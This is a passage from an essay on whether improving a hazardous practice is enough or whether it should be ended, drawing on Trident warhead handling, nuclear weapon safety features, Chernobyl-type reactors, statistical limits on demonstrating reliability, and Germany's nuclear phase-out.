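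Cost was a bigger obstacle. The seven options Harvey and Michalowski studied would have cost $1.8–5 billion and taken two to five years, according to the Stanford University News Service. New warheads would also have needed a few nuclear tests, when the United States had suspended testing and a permanent ban was in prospect. But Harvey and Michalowski judged the operational losses minor, especially as an arms treaty was expected to remove about half of the warheads from each missile. Removing one warhead would recover all the range lost by switching to a safer third-stage propellant.

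Both courses were based on the assumption that the decision was about the missile's design. But a narrower practice, moving and lifting missiles with the warheads already attached, was what put warheads at risk from a dropped missile. Its purpose was to get armed missiles into submarines, and crews could also do that by lowering the missile into the tube first and fitting the warheads afterwards.

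Harvey and Michalowski report that the Navy began to move D-5 missiles and warheads separately, and they credit the Drell panel with recommending the change. Once the missile is in its tube, crews place a servicing compartment over the opening, remove the missile's nose and install the warheads one at a time, bringing each from storage in an armoured container.

The substitute was easy to adopt because crews could already fit, remove and service warheads on either model without lifting the missile out. The change therefore needed no new warhead or nuclear tests, and it did not reduce the missile's range.

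Accounts differ on how far the change went. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, writes that the Navy no longer loaded Trident missiles with their warheads in place, and quotes Drell as saying there was now "no worry" about a warhead explosion at the dock. But Harvey and Michalowski say that crews were still assembling the Trident C-4 with its warheads on shore. Harvey and Michalowski expected the Navy to adopt the new procedure for the C-4 eventually.

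A later accident supports their narrower account. The Washington Times (2004) reported that workers lifting a missile out of a submarine near Silverdale, Washington, struck its nose on a ladder left in the tube. The ladder made a nine-inch gash that came within inches of a warhead. Officials said that no lifting accident could have set off a nuclear explosion, but a severe one might have released plutonium.

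The missile was probably a C-4. Silverdale's submarines carried that model in the early 1990s, and the last C-4s to go to sea were unloaded there from the USS Alabama in October 2005 (Popejoy, 2005, *USS Alabama Offloads Last of C4 Trident Missiles*). If so, the Navy ended the practice for its new missile within a few years of the Drell report but continued it for the old one for another decade, stopping only when it retired the C-4.

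| Practice as described | What ending it would involve | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Trident | Retiring the missiles and submarines | The country loses its main protection against a surprise attack |
| Moving missiles with warheads attached | Fitting warheads after the missile is in its tube | No crane lifts a missile and its warheads together |
| Moving D-5 missiles with warheads attached | The same change, for the D-5 only | Crews still lift armed C-4s |

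Harvey told the Stanford University News Service that the broadest option, retiring Trident, was not viable because Trident was the only American force on daily alert that could survive an unexpected attack. Anyone deciding about Trident as a whole would have agreed and moved on to improvements. But handling, inspection and servicing took up at most a few tenths of a percent of a warhead's life, so the Navy could change the dangerous part of that work and leave the rest alone.

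### Whether the redesign was still worth having

Separate handling removed one way an accident could happen. A submarine in port still had armed missiles on board, so a fire, a collision or sabotage could expose the warheads to burning propellant. Harvey and Michalowski knew about the new loading procedure but continued to recommend safer warheads. Their worst case was a detonation in one launch tube that spread to all 24 missiles and broke open the submarine's reactor.

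They also thought that an accident would endanger the purpose itself. They argued that the Trident programme would have survived a major accident politically at the height of the Cold War, but very likely would not by 1993.

The government decided against the redesign. John Deutch, a senior Defense Department official, told Congress in May 1993 that insensitive explosive in the W88 would not be worth more than $3 billion. Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories, quotes this testimony with approval. The testimony carries more weight because Deutch generally favoured designing and testing new weapons. A week later the admiral in charge of the missiles said that changing the explosive would not make the weapon any safer. That is hard to believe, because insensitive explosive is much harder to detonate. He may have meant that the gain would be negligible once the loading procedure had changed.

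Drell came to oppose new warheads. With Bob Peurifoy, a weapons engineer, he argued that a warhead altered after testing had ended would be less trustworthy, and that an end to testing would do more for nuclear safety worldwide. If the Trident still needed work, they suggested, the Navy could improve it without altering the warhead: it could fit a blast shield around the third stage, change that stage's propellant, or leave the stage out and carry four warheads. The panel's original question had not included these options.

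The Navy has kept both materials that worried the panel. A later refurbishment programme for the W88 included renewing its conventional explosive, according to the Naval Submarine League. Seapower reports that Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the missile programme, has said the Navy is the only user of class 1.1 propellant and has no need to change it. The decision was defensible in 1993, but it relied on crews following the new procedure for as long as the missile was in service.

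### How a nuclear weapon resists an accident

Safety improvements inside the weapon have a better record than the Trident dispute suggests. With early American bombs, crews guarded against accidents simply by keeping the nuclear material apart from the explosive until they armed the bomb. In the late 1950s the military introduced sealed weapons, with the plutonium permanently inside the explosive, so that they would be ready at once. An internal history from the weapons laboratory Sandia, quoted by the National Security Archive, calls the earlier protection "visible and almost absolute". Engineers have since tried to make up for the loss of that protection.

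An accident can set off a sealed weapon in two ways. Stray electricity can reach the detonators, or an impact or fire can set off the explosive directly.

Designers enclose the parts that fire the weapon in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can pass through the barrier only when two switches, called strong links, are both closed. One closes when an operator enters a code, and the other closes when the weapon senses the motions of a real flight to its target. Tests and analysis give confidence that each strong link will fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million.

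A hot enough fire could defeat both strong links at once, so multiplying their failure rates would not give the chance of both failing. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and build it to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire should then disable the weapon before it destroys the strong links.

The explosive needs separate treatment because a blow can set it off without electricity. A full nuclear explosion depends on compressing the plutonium evenly from all sides. If the explosive is set off at only one point, it compresses the plutonium unevenly, and a well-designed weapon will produce almost no nuclear energy. Engineers call such a weapon one-point safe.

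In 1968 the United States turned these aims into numbers, which Drell and colleagues set out:

- If the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The design of the weapon must ensure this without help from a separate safety device.
- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
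- In an accident, that chance must be no more than one in a million for each warhead exposed.

The last figure is per accident, so the total risk also depends on the number of accidents. Mello counts 32 serious American nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion in those thirty years would have been about one in 30,000. Fewer accidents would have reduced that chance, whatever the design of the weapon.

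The 1968 standard left two gaps, apart from the question of whether anyone can prove a figure of one in a million. First, its rule on explosives covers detonation at one point, but fragments from a Trident motor might hit a warhead at several points almost simultaneously. Harvey and Michalowski thought this was unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion, and expected any yield to be tens of tons of TNT rather than hundreds of kilotons. Second, as late as 1990 no numerical standard covered the dispersal of plutonium, although this was the harm that the accidents at Palomares and Thule had caused.

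Insensitive high explosive is the main protection against dispersal. According to Drell and colleagues, conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300. An aircraft crash can easily exceed 100 miles an hour but will rarely reach 1,200. Insensitive explosive will still burn in a fire, but a burning warhead contaminates about one square kilometre, compared with roughly a hundred if its explosive detonates. Insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so using it makes a warhead heavier.

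Mello infers that insensitive explosive removes about 99 percent of the danger of dispersal. His figure assumes that conventional explosive always detonates in an accident, but often it only burns. He counts two accidents in which the explosive detonated and scattered plutonium and six in which warheads burned. At the areas given above, and with one warhead per accident, these eight accidents would have contaminated about 206 square kilometres with conventional explosive and 8 with the insensitive kind. The reduction is therefore slightly smaller, at 96 percent.

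Designers can also put the plutonium in a fire-resistant pit, a shell that can contain the molten metal for several hours in an aircraft-fuel fire at about 1,000°C. Burning missile propellant is much hotter and may breach the shell, which also gives no protection if the explosive detonates. A fire-resistant pit therefore adds little safety to a Trident warhead with conventional explosive.

These are strong improvements because they don't depend on anyone noticing a warning or obeying a rule. But they arrived slowly. Sandia developed the system of strong and weak links in 1972, and the first weapons with it entered service in 1977. By 1990 only about half of the stockpile had it, and a quarter had insensitive explosive. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's experts identified four weapon types in the mid-1970s that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their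 recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types were still a concern in the 1980s.

The accident record is also weaker evidence for the improvements than it first appears. Harvey and Michalowski found no known accident that had scattered plutonium from an American weapon since 1968. But the armed flights ended that year, and the first weapon with the new links entered service nine years later. For the early part of the period, the end of airborne alert is the more likely reason that no such accidents occurred.

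### Chernobyl's surviving reactors

The strongest civilian case for improvement comes from the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. This large Soviet power reactor uses graphite to slow its neutrons, so that they cause more fissions, and water to carry away the heat. The practice to assess is running RBMKs, and its purpose is to produce electricity. Defining the practice as "nuclear power" would have put every Soviet reactor in question, including types without the RBMK's main flaw, while defining it as the turbine test under way that night would have left the flaw in every other RBMK.

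The flaw was that boiling increased the reactor's power. Water absorbs some neutrons, so when it turns to steam, more neutrons are left to cause fissions. The added power boils more water, which raises the power again. Engineers measure this effect with the void coefficient, which is positive if steam speeds up the reaction.

They often express it as a multiple of β, the fraction of neutrons that are delayed. A reactor more than 1β above critical can run away on prompt neutrons alone, as Slotin's plutonium core did. Changes after the accident reduced the RBMK's void coefficient from about +4.7β to about +0.7β. Roughly speaking, turning all the cooling water to steam would once have taken a steady reactor far past 1β. After the changes, steam alone should leave it below 1β, although the coefficient is still positive.

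Engineers achieved this by putting 80 to 90 fixed neutron absorbers in each core, so that the water absorbed a smaller share of the neutrons. They raised the fuel's enrichment from 2 to 2.4 percent to make up for the neutrons lost, and told operators to keep more control rods in the core. They also redesigned the rods. The old ones had graphite sections that could briefly increase the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in, which is why pressing the emergency button at Chernobyl helped cause the explosion. Inserting the rods now took 12 seconds instead of 18, and a new fast shutdown system could act in about two and a half.

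Most of these changes altered the physics of the core, which makes them more dependable than new instructions would have been. No RBMK has exploded since, which is encouraging, but the type had also run for more than a decade before 1986 without exploding.

Governments drew opposite conclusions about reactors that had received much the same improvements. Ukraine closed Chernobyl's other three units in 1991, 1996 and 2000. Lithuania closed its two at Ignalina at the end of 2004 and the end of 2009, because the European Union had made this a condition of membership. Russia kept all eleven of its units running into the late 2010s, then began retiring them after about 45 years of service, starting with the four oldest, two at Leningrad and two at Kursk. The closure of Kursk 2 in January 2024 left seven in operation, at Leningrad, Kursk and Smolensk.

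Russia has been replacing its RBMK reactors with pressurised-water reactors, in which losing water tends to slow the reaction. The substitute removes the flaw that the improvement only reduced, but it took decades to build. In 1986, Russia's realistic choice was between improving the RBMKs soon and doing without much of their electricity. Improving them may have been the right choice for those years, but that is not a reason to run them indefinitely.

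### Requiring companies to look for alternatives

Companies can avoid this step by never listing a substitute. In March 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to prevent that at some of the country's most hazardous plants. The rule required oil refineries and chemical manufacturers covered by the agency's accident-prevention programme to examine safer technologies and alternatives when reviewing the hazards of their processes.

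A smaller group of plants also had to assess whether the alternatives were practicable. It included plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, plants that had recently had a reportable accident, and refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic acid, to make a component of petrol. These plants had to adopt at least one safeguard where it was practicable. The safeguard could be a safer process or a passive barrier such as a containment wall, so a company could comply without ending the hazardous practice.

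Supporters argued that companies overlook safer processes unless they are required to look for them, and that people living nearby bear a risk they did not choose. The chemical industry's history partly supports them. Hendershot describes how manufacturers of acrylate esters, used in paints and plastics, once relied on a process involving acetylene, carbon monoxide and a toxic nickel compound. Most later switched to a propylene-based process, in which the main remaining hazard is fire. The example also supports opponents of the rule, because the industry found a safer process without it.

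Industry groups objected to the cost and argued that companies' engineers know their processes better than a regulator does. They also warned that an alternative can move a risk instead of removing it. For instance, refineries could use sulphuric acid instead of hydrogen fluoride, but they would need far more acid and would have to transport much of it. In another example, from Hendershot, carbon dioxide replaces a flammable, toxic solvent but has to be used at high pressure.

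The objection about shifted risks is a good reason not to impose one technology on every plant, but a much weaker argument against making companies examine the alternatives, because they would discover such a problem by examining them. The stronger objection to requiring this analysis is that a company could treat it as paperwork and reject every alternative as impracticable. Requiring some plants to adopt a safeguard partly addressed that problem.

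The requirement has been politically fragile. The EPA adopted an earlier version in January 2017, after a 2013 fertiliser explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas, but repealed it in 2019 before it took effect. In March 2025, under a new administration, the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule too. That rule gave companies until May 2027 to complete their first analyses, so as of late 2026 there are not enough results to show whether the requirement leads companies to adopt safer processes.

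## Judging whether an improvement can be shown to be enough

Designers can usually explain what an improvement is meant to do. The people responsible also need to know, before the next accident, whether it lowers the risk enough.

It takes little evidence to show that ending a practice removes the hazard. Once bombers stop carrying nuclear bombs, a crash can't scatter plutonium, and confirming this doesn't require a record of thousands of missions. An improvement lets the practice continue, so its supporters must show that accidents will now be rare enough to accept. When the possible loss is very large, the acceptable chance of an accident is very small, which makes it hard to demonstrate that the improvement is enough.

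In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants can be shown to be safe enough. A common target for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers who met the target would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

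### The rule of three

An operation such as a flight, an emergency shutdown or an AI model's response to a request has some unknown chance p of ending in an accident each time. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an accident is (1 − p)^n.

A clean record cannot show that p is zero, but it can make large values of p implausible. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have given the clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value they cannot reject therefore satisfies

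(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without an accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. After 300 accident-free trials, the bound is about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million accident-free trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one accident happens.

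Russia's eleven RBMK reactors ran for more than 300 reactor-years between the Chernobyl accident and the first retirements, and none exploded. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one explosion per hundred reactor-years. With eleven reactors running, a rate just below that bound would still mean an explosion about every nine years. The true rate may be far lower, but the changes to the physics of the core are a much better reason for confidence than the clean record.

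The rule also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same throughout, that someone would notice a failure, and that the trials resemble real operation. For example, three million tests in calm weather are poor evidence about how a system will perform in storms.

### How far testing can go

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, calculated how long such tests would take for a control system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Waiting for one failure would therefore take 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time. They thought that test budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

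Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with evidence. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for T hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is T / (T + t). The observer should therefore give even odds on another T hours, and would need to have watched a billion hours without a failure to give even odds on a billion more. If an engineer tests a system for a thousand hours and then claims it will run for a million, that claim must rest almost entirely on what the engineer believed before the test.

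Testers normally fix faults as they find them, but progress toward the target slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Those that remain cause failures less often, so each repair achieves less. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

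A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble. The operating record from before an accident describes the old system, so if engineers change the system substantially afterwards, they can no longer count all the earlier clean trials towards n.

Both works are about software, but Littlewood and Strigini trace the problem to subtle design faults, which any complex system can have. Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this progress but pointed out that engineers still have to trust that the simulation is faithful and that the checking program detects wrong answers. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all systems.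 What engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence available and what they know about similar systems.

### The crash rate on airborne alert

The surviving counts allow a rough estimate of the crash rate on SAC's armed flights. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a crew flew for 24 hours, so keeping twelve bombers in the air took about twelve sorties a day.

| Period | Armed sorties a day | Total sorties |
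|---|---|---|
| Start of Chrome Dome, November 1961, to Palomares, January 1966 | 12 | 18,400 |
| Extra flights during the Cuban missile crisis | – | 1,700 |
| Palomares to Thule, January 1968 | 3 to 4 | 2,600 |
| Whole period | – | 22,700 |

SAC's year-end counts for 1963 and 1964 were slightly below twelve, which would lower the total to about 21,000. Roughly 22,000 is a fair middle figure.

The crashes at Palomares and Thule clearly belong in the calculation. Including the Maryland crash of January 1964 is arguable, because the bomber had completed its alert mission and was flying home. Two or three crashes in about 22,000 sorties is a rate of one per 7,500 to 11,000 sorties.

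| | Twelve sorties a day | Four sorties a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between crashes | 1.7 to 2.5 years | 5 to 7.5 years |
| Chance of a crash within two years | 55 to 69% | 23 to 32% |
| Chance of a crash within ten years | 98% or more | 73 to 86% |

The reduction after Palomares more than halved the chance of a crash in the next two years, but another crash within ten years was still more likely than not.

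The Thule crash came just two years after Palomares, which was somewhat unlucky but should not have astonished anyone. The estimate is slightly circular because it includes Thule. Without Thule, one or two crashes in about 20,000 sorties would still have implied a 14 to 25 percent chance of a crash over those two years.

A rate based on only three crashes is imprecise, and the usual 95 percent range runs from one crash per 2,500 sorties to one per 36,000. The starting date matters less. Adding the 6,000 missions flown by early 1961, about 3,600 more before November, and the crashes at Goldsboro and in California gives about one crash per 6,300 to 7,900 sorties.

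SAC could not have shown by flying that a safety improvement had solved the problem. If engineers had claimed a new rate of one crash in 100,000 sorties, confirming it would have taken 300,000 sorties without a crash, or 68 years at twelve a day. At four a day it would have taken 205 years, so flying fewer sorties reduced the danger but also meant that evidence accumulated more slowly.

People can also give a short accident-free record too much credit. During the Cuban missile crisis, SAC flew 2,088 armed sorties in about a month without a serious accident, and President Kennedy presented General Power with a flight safety award. By the rule of three, that record only gives an upper bound of one crash per 700 sorties. At the rates estimated above, SAC had about a four in five chance of completing the month without a crash.

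Crash records are even weaker evidence that the bombs themselves were safe. The five crashes between 1961 and 1968 involved 14 bombs, and none produced a nuclear explosion. Even if each bomb counts as an independent trial, this rules out only a chance of nuclear explosion above about one in five per bomb. Confidence in meeting the official limit of one in a million per warhead in an accident has to come from engineering analysis.

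### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Engineers who cannot run millions of trials calculate the risk instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of an accident only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(accident) = P(accident | analysis sound) × P(sound) + P(accident | analysis flawed) × P(flawed)

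The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The second term of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues think the hardest term to estimate is the chance of an accident if the analysis is flawed. For an improvement made after an accident, the accident rate before the change is a natural starting point for this estimate, because if the analysis is wrong, the improvement may have achieved nothing.

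Suppose a plant used to have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year. Engineers add a safeguard and calculate that the chance is now one in 100,000. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a serious mistake in their analysis. The yearly chance is then

0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. The safeguard is well worth having, because it has cut the risk by a factor of about twenty. But the risk is still fifty times what the engineers calculated, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Improving the calculated figure another tenfold would make hardly any difference, whereas halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve the risk. An independent check of the analysis would therefore be worth more than a further refinement of the safeguard.

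The result depends on the 5 percent, which is a guess, but leaving the term out amounts to setting it at zero, which is a worse guess. Ord and colleagues collected ordinary error rates for comparison. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. None of these is a safety analysis, so they are only a rough guide.

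Experts also make such mistakes when the stakes are high. In March 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons because lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, contributed energy that was left out of their model. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

A safety analysis can be flawed even when the practice it covers is safe. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York State, physicists put the chance that it would destroy the Earth through one exotic process at below two in a billion a year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would have given a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider ran for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap. The argument had used the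 Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare survival was. The operators had relied on an unsound argument for those five years, although the corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion.

Extremely small risk estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, at less than 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure that the argument behind an estimate is sound, so the figure is weak evidence about the actual risk.

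If an accident happens after its risk was judged negligible, readers should greatly raise their estimate of the chance that the analysis was flawed. In the one-in-a-billion example, the reader began with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. Before the catastrophe, there was a one in a billion chance that the analysis was sound and the catastrophe would still happen, and a one in a million chance that the analysis was flawed and the catastrophe would happen. The second case is a thousand times more likely, so if the catastrophe happens, the chance that the analysis was flawed rises from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent.

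After an accident, investigators usually find the cause, correct it and recalculate the risk. The new figure may be as low as the old one, but it often comes from the same people using the same methods, and they have just missed something important. Unless the investigators find out why it was missed and look for similar omissions, they should trust the new figure less than they trusted the original. An accident is weaker evidence against an analysis that had treated it as fairly likely. If SAC's planners had expected a crash every two years, a crash would have given them little reason to doubt their estimate.

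Taken too far, this reasoning would forbid almost everything, because any analysis might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues answer that the extra term matters only when the calculated chance is tiny and the possible loss is enormous. An additional one in a million chance of a house fire, for example, is not worth worrying about.

### Signs that an improvement is failing

Operating experience can reveal a failing improvement long before there is enough of it to prove a successful one.

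One sign that an improvement can't be shown to be enough is that the same kind of accident keeps happening for different reasons. The five airborne alert crashes had five different causes. Besides the collision at Palomares and the cabin fire at Thule, Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a wing failure at Goldsboro and turbulence that tore off the tail over Maryland. In California the cabin lost pressure, so the crew descended, used too much fuel and could not reach their tanker. Strengthening the B-52's structure after Goldsboro did not protect it against a cabin fire.

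The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of accidents whose cause has occurred only once to estimate how much of the risk comes from causes that have not yet appeared. All five crashes of the armed flights had different causes, which suggests that most of the danger lay in causes SAC had not yet seen. Five crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but fixing each cause after it appeared was unlikely to make the flights safe.

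Safeguards that fail together, as the alarm and shut-off did at Buncefield, are another sign. Having separate teams design the safeguards does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers produced 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for any programmer to handle correctly.

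Testing may not reveal a shared weakness in time. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails whenever two of them fail at once. If their failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in a hundred million hours. If a shared weakness instead made it fail once in 100,000 hours, a year of continuous testing would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Investigators should therefore take seriously any incident in which one cause disabled two safeguards, even if a third one worked.

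A growing reliance on procedure is harder to notice because each new rule looks sensible by itself. To detect it, managers can sort the changes made after recent incidents by level in the hierarchy of controls. If nearly all of them are new checklists, warnings and training courses, safety increasingly depends on people behaving perfectly. The rules Los Alamos adopted after Daghlian's death had this weakness.

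Repeated near misses may be the most useful sign because they are much more common than accidents. Hendershot treats an accident precursor as a warning of something more serious. If a plant has five near misses a year and one in fifty would develop into an accident, it can expect an accident about every ten years, but managers can notice the pattern of near misses within a year or two.

However, the number of reports also rises when staff become more willing to admit mistakes, so it can mislead. A better measure is how many safeguards were still working in each incident. At Goldsboro, only one switch kept a bomb from detonating, so that accident was much more alarming than one in which several safeguards still worked.

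### When other evidence justifies more confidence

Understanding how a system behaves and testing it beyond normal use can justify much more confidence than the number of accident-free trials. Engineers can judge whether a bridge will stand without building three million of them, because they understand how steel behaves and can load a beam far beyond what it will carry in use.

Using independent safeguards in layers can greatly reduce the testing needed to support a safety claim. Engineers can show that a safeguard fails less than once in a thousand times by running about 3,000 tests without a failure. Testing two safeguards to this level, as with a warhead's two strong links, takes about 6,000 tests. If the two are independent, the results support a claim that both fail together less than once in a million times. Testing the whole system to the same level would take three million trials.

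The saving depends on the safeguards failing independently. If each fails once in 1,000 times, and just 5 percent of each one's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, they fail together about once in 20,000 times, fifty times as often as if they were independent. Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns when the parts have separate housings, separate power supplies and good shielding, but they reject it for design errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that using several versions of a program brings some gain in reliability, but they found no agreement on how large it is.

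A simple backup can support a stronger claim. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the right arrangement of a system's parts can reduce the evidence needed for high confidence. One arrangement pairs a complicated main system with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most about one in a million. A faultless backup works even on inputs that are hard for any other system to handle. But assessors need good grounds for the 1 percent, and they must not have based both figures on the same mistaken assumption.

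Systems that act only rarely are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli's million-year test was for a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. The same calculation gives 16 days for a system that handles one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

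Precursor data can test a risk analysis before a serious accident occurs. An analysis that estimates the probability of a rare disaster usually also predicts how often smaller failures will occur. If it predicts ten stuck gauges a year and the plant has forty, something in the analysis is wrong. If the smaller failures occur at about the predicted rates, the estimate for the disaster becomes more credible, provided that the disaster would develop from those same failures.

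Independent lines of argument help in a similar way, because each can cover some of the doubt left by the one before. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it produced would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If they didn't keep a charge either, they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted further work before anyone treated the safety report as the final word.

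Another option is to require less reliability from any single safeguard. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If they needed a lower risk, they had to add separate protection. Requirements have not always been this modest. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system for Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, but the requirement for a proposed successor was one in a billion. They had seen no matching progress in the ability to show that a system met such a requirement.

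Regulators sometimes approve a system without this proof. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on its flight computers, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. A system can be very reliable before anyone can prove it. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' down-time a year, but the evidence came from many copies in daily use, and in January 1990 the network had a large outage. Learning from use is reasonable when a failure means lost telephone calls, but much harder to defend when the first failure could contaminate a city.

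Engineering evidence therefore deserves most weight when engineers can test the parts separately, the safeguards have different causes of failure, and operating data can show whether the analysis is wrong. The strong links inside a modern warhead largely meet these conditions, because engineers can heat, crush and electrify them in a laboratory as often as they need to. The armed flights did not meet them, because SAC could test a wing or a refuelling boom but had no comparable way to test the whole combination of aircraft, tanker, crew and weather. Five crashes, each with a different cause, gave it little basis for predicting the next one.

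## Counting the harm that ending a practice can cause

Evidence that the old hazard has gone is not enough to show that people are safer, because the substitute, or the lack of one, may also do harm.

Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) is the standard treatment of this problem. It collects cases in which American efforts to protect health and the environment created new risks, such as chemical bans that led to more dangerous substitutes. In their terms, the target risk is the risk a decision is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any risk it increases. A countervailing risk may be of the same kind as the target risk or a different kind, and it may fall on the same people or on others. It is easiest to miss when both the kind of harm and the people affected are different, as they were when refrigerator makers switched to CFCs.

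### Four ways stopping does harm

- The substitute has its own risk. A power company that closes a reactor may burn more coal, which pollutes the air.
- The purpose goes unserved. If nothing fully replaces the reactor, electricity becomes scarcer or dearer and some people heat their homes less.
- The hazard moves to someone less careful. A firm that stops making a toxic chemical may buy it from a contractor with older tanks and fewer inspections. The firm's own accident record improves while the chance of a leak somewhere goes up.
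- Skills or information are lost. People get worse at work they no longer do, and a closed operation stops producing data. This matters most if the practice may have to resume, or if another emergency calls for the same skills.

Many environmentalists have distrusted this kind of accounting. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, says that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency had removed risk from the agency's list of guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental leaders. These leaders believed that centring the agency's work on risk analysis held back regulation.

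Opponents of ending a practice can always suggest another possible side effect, and the practice continues while someone studies it. The remedy is to quantify the side effects and to count the side benefits of stopping as carefully as the side harms.

### Germany's reactors and the coal that replaced them

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three stopped in April 2023. Germans still needed the electricity, so the harm from the closures depended on which power stations replaced the reactors.

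Power stations' records don't show what they would have produced if the closed reactors had stayed open. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated this in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They used hourly data on power plant operations to train a machine-learning model of how plants respond to grid conditions, then used it to predict the plants' output with the closed reactors still running. The difference between actual and predicted output is the replacement power, most of which came from coal-fired plants in Germany and net imports of electricity.

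In the 2019 working paper, the economists next estimated how many deaths the extra coal-burning caused. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, they combined the change in output at each plant with the number of people living around it and with estimates of the pollution's harm from ESCAPE, a European research project. They arrived at about 1,100 additional deaths a year. At $7.9 million per life, that comes to $8.7 billion a year, out of an estimated total cost of about $12 billion.

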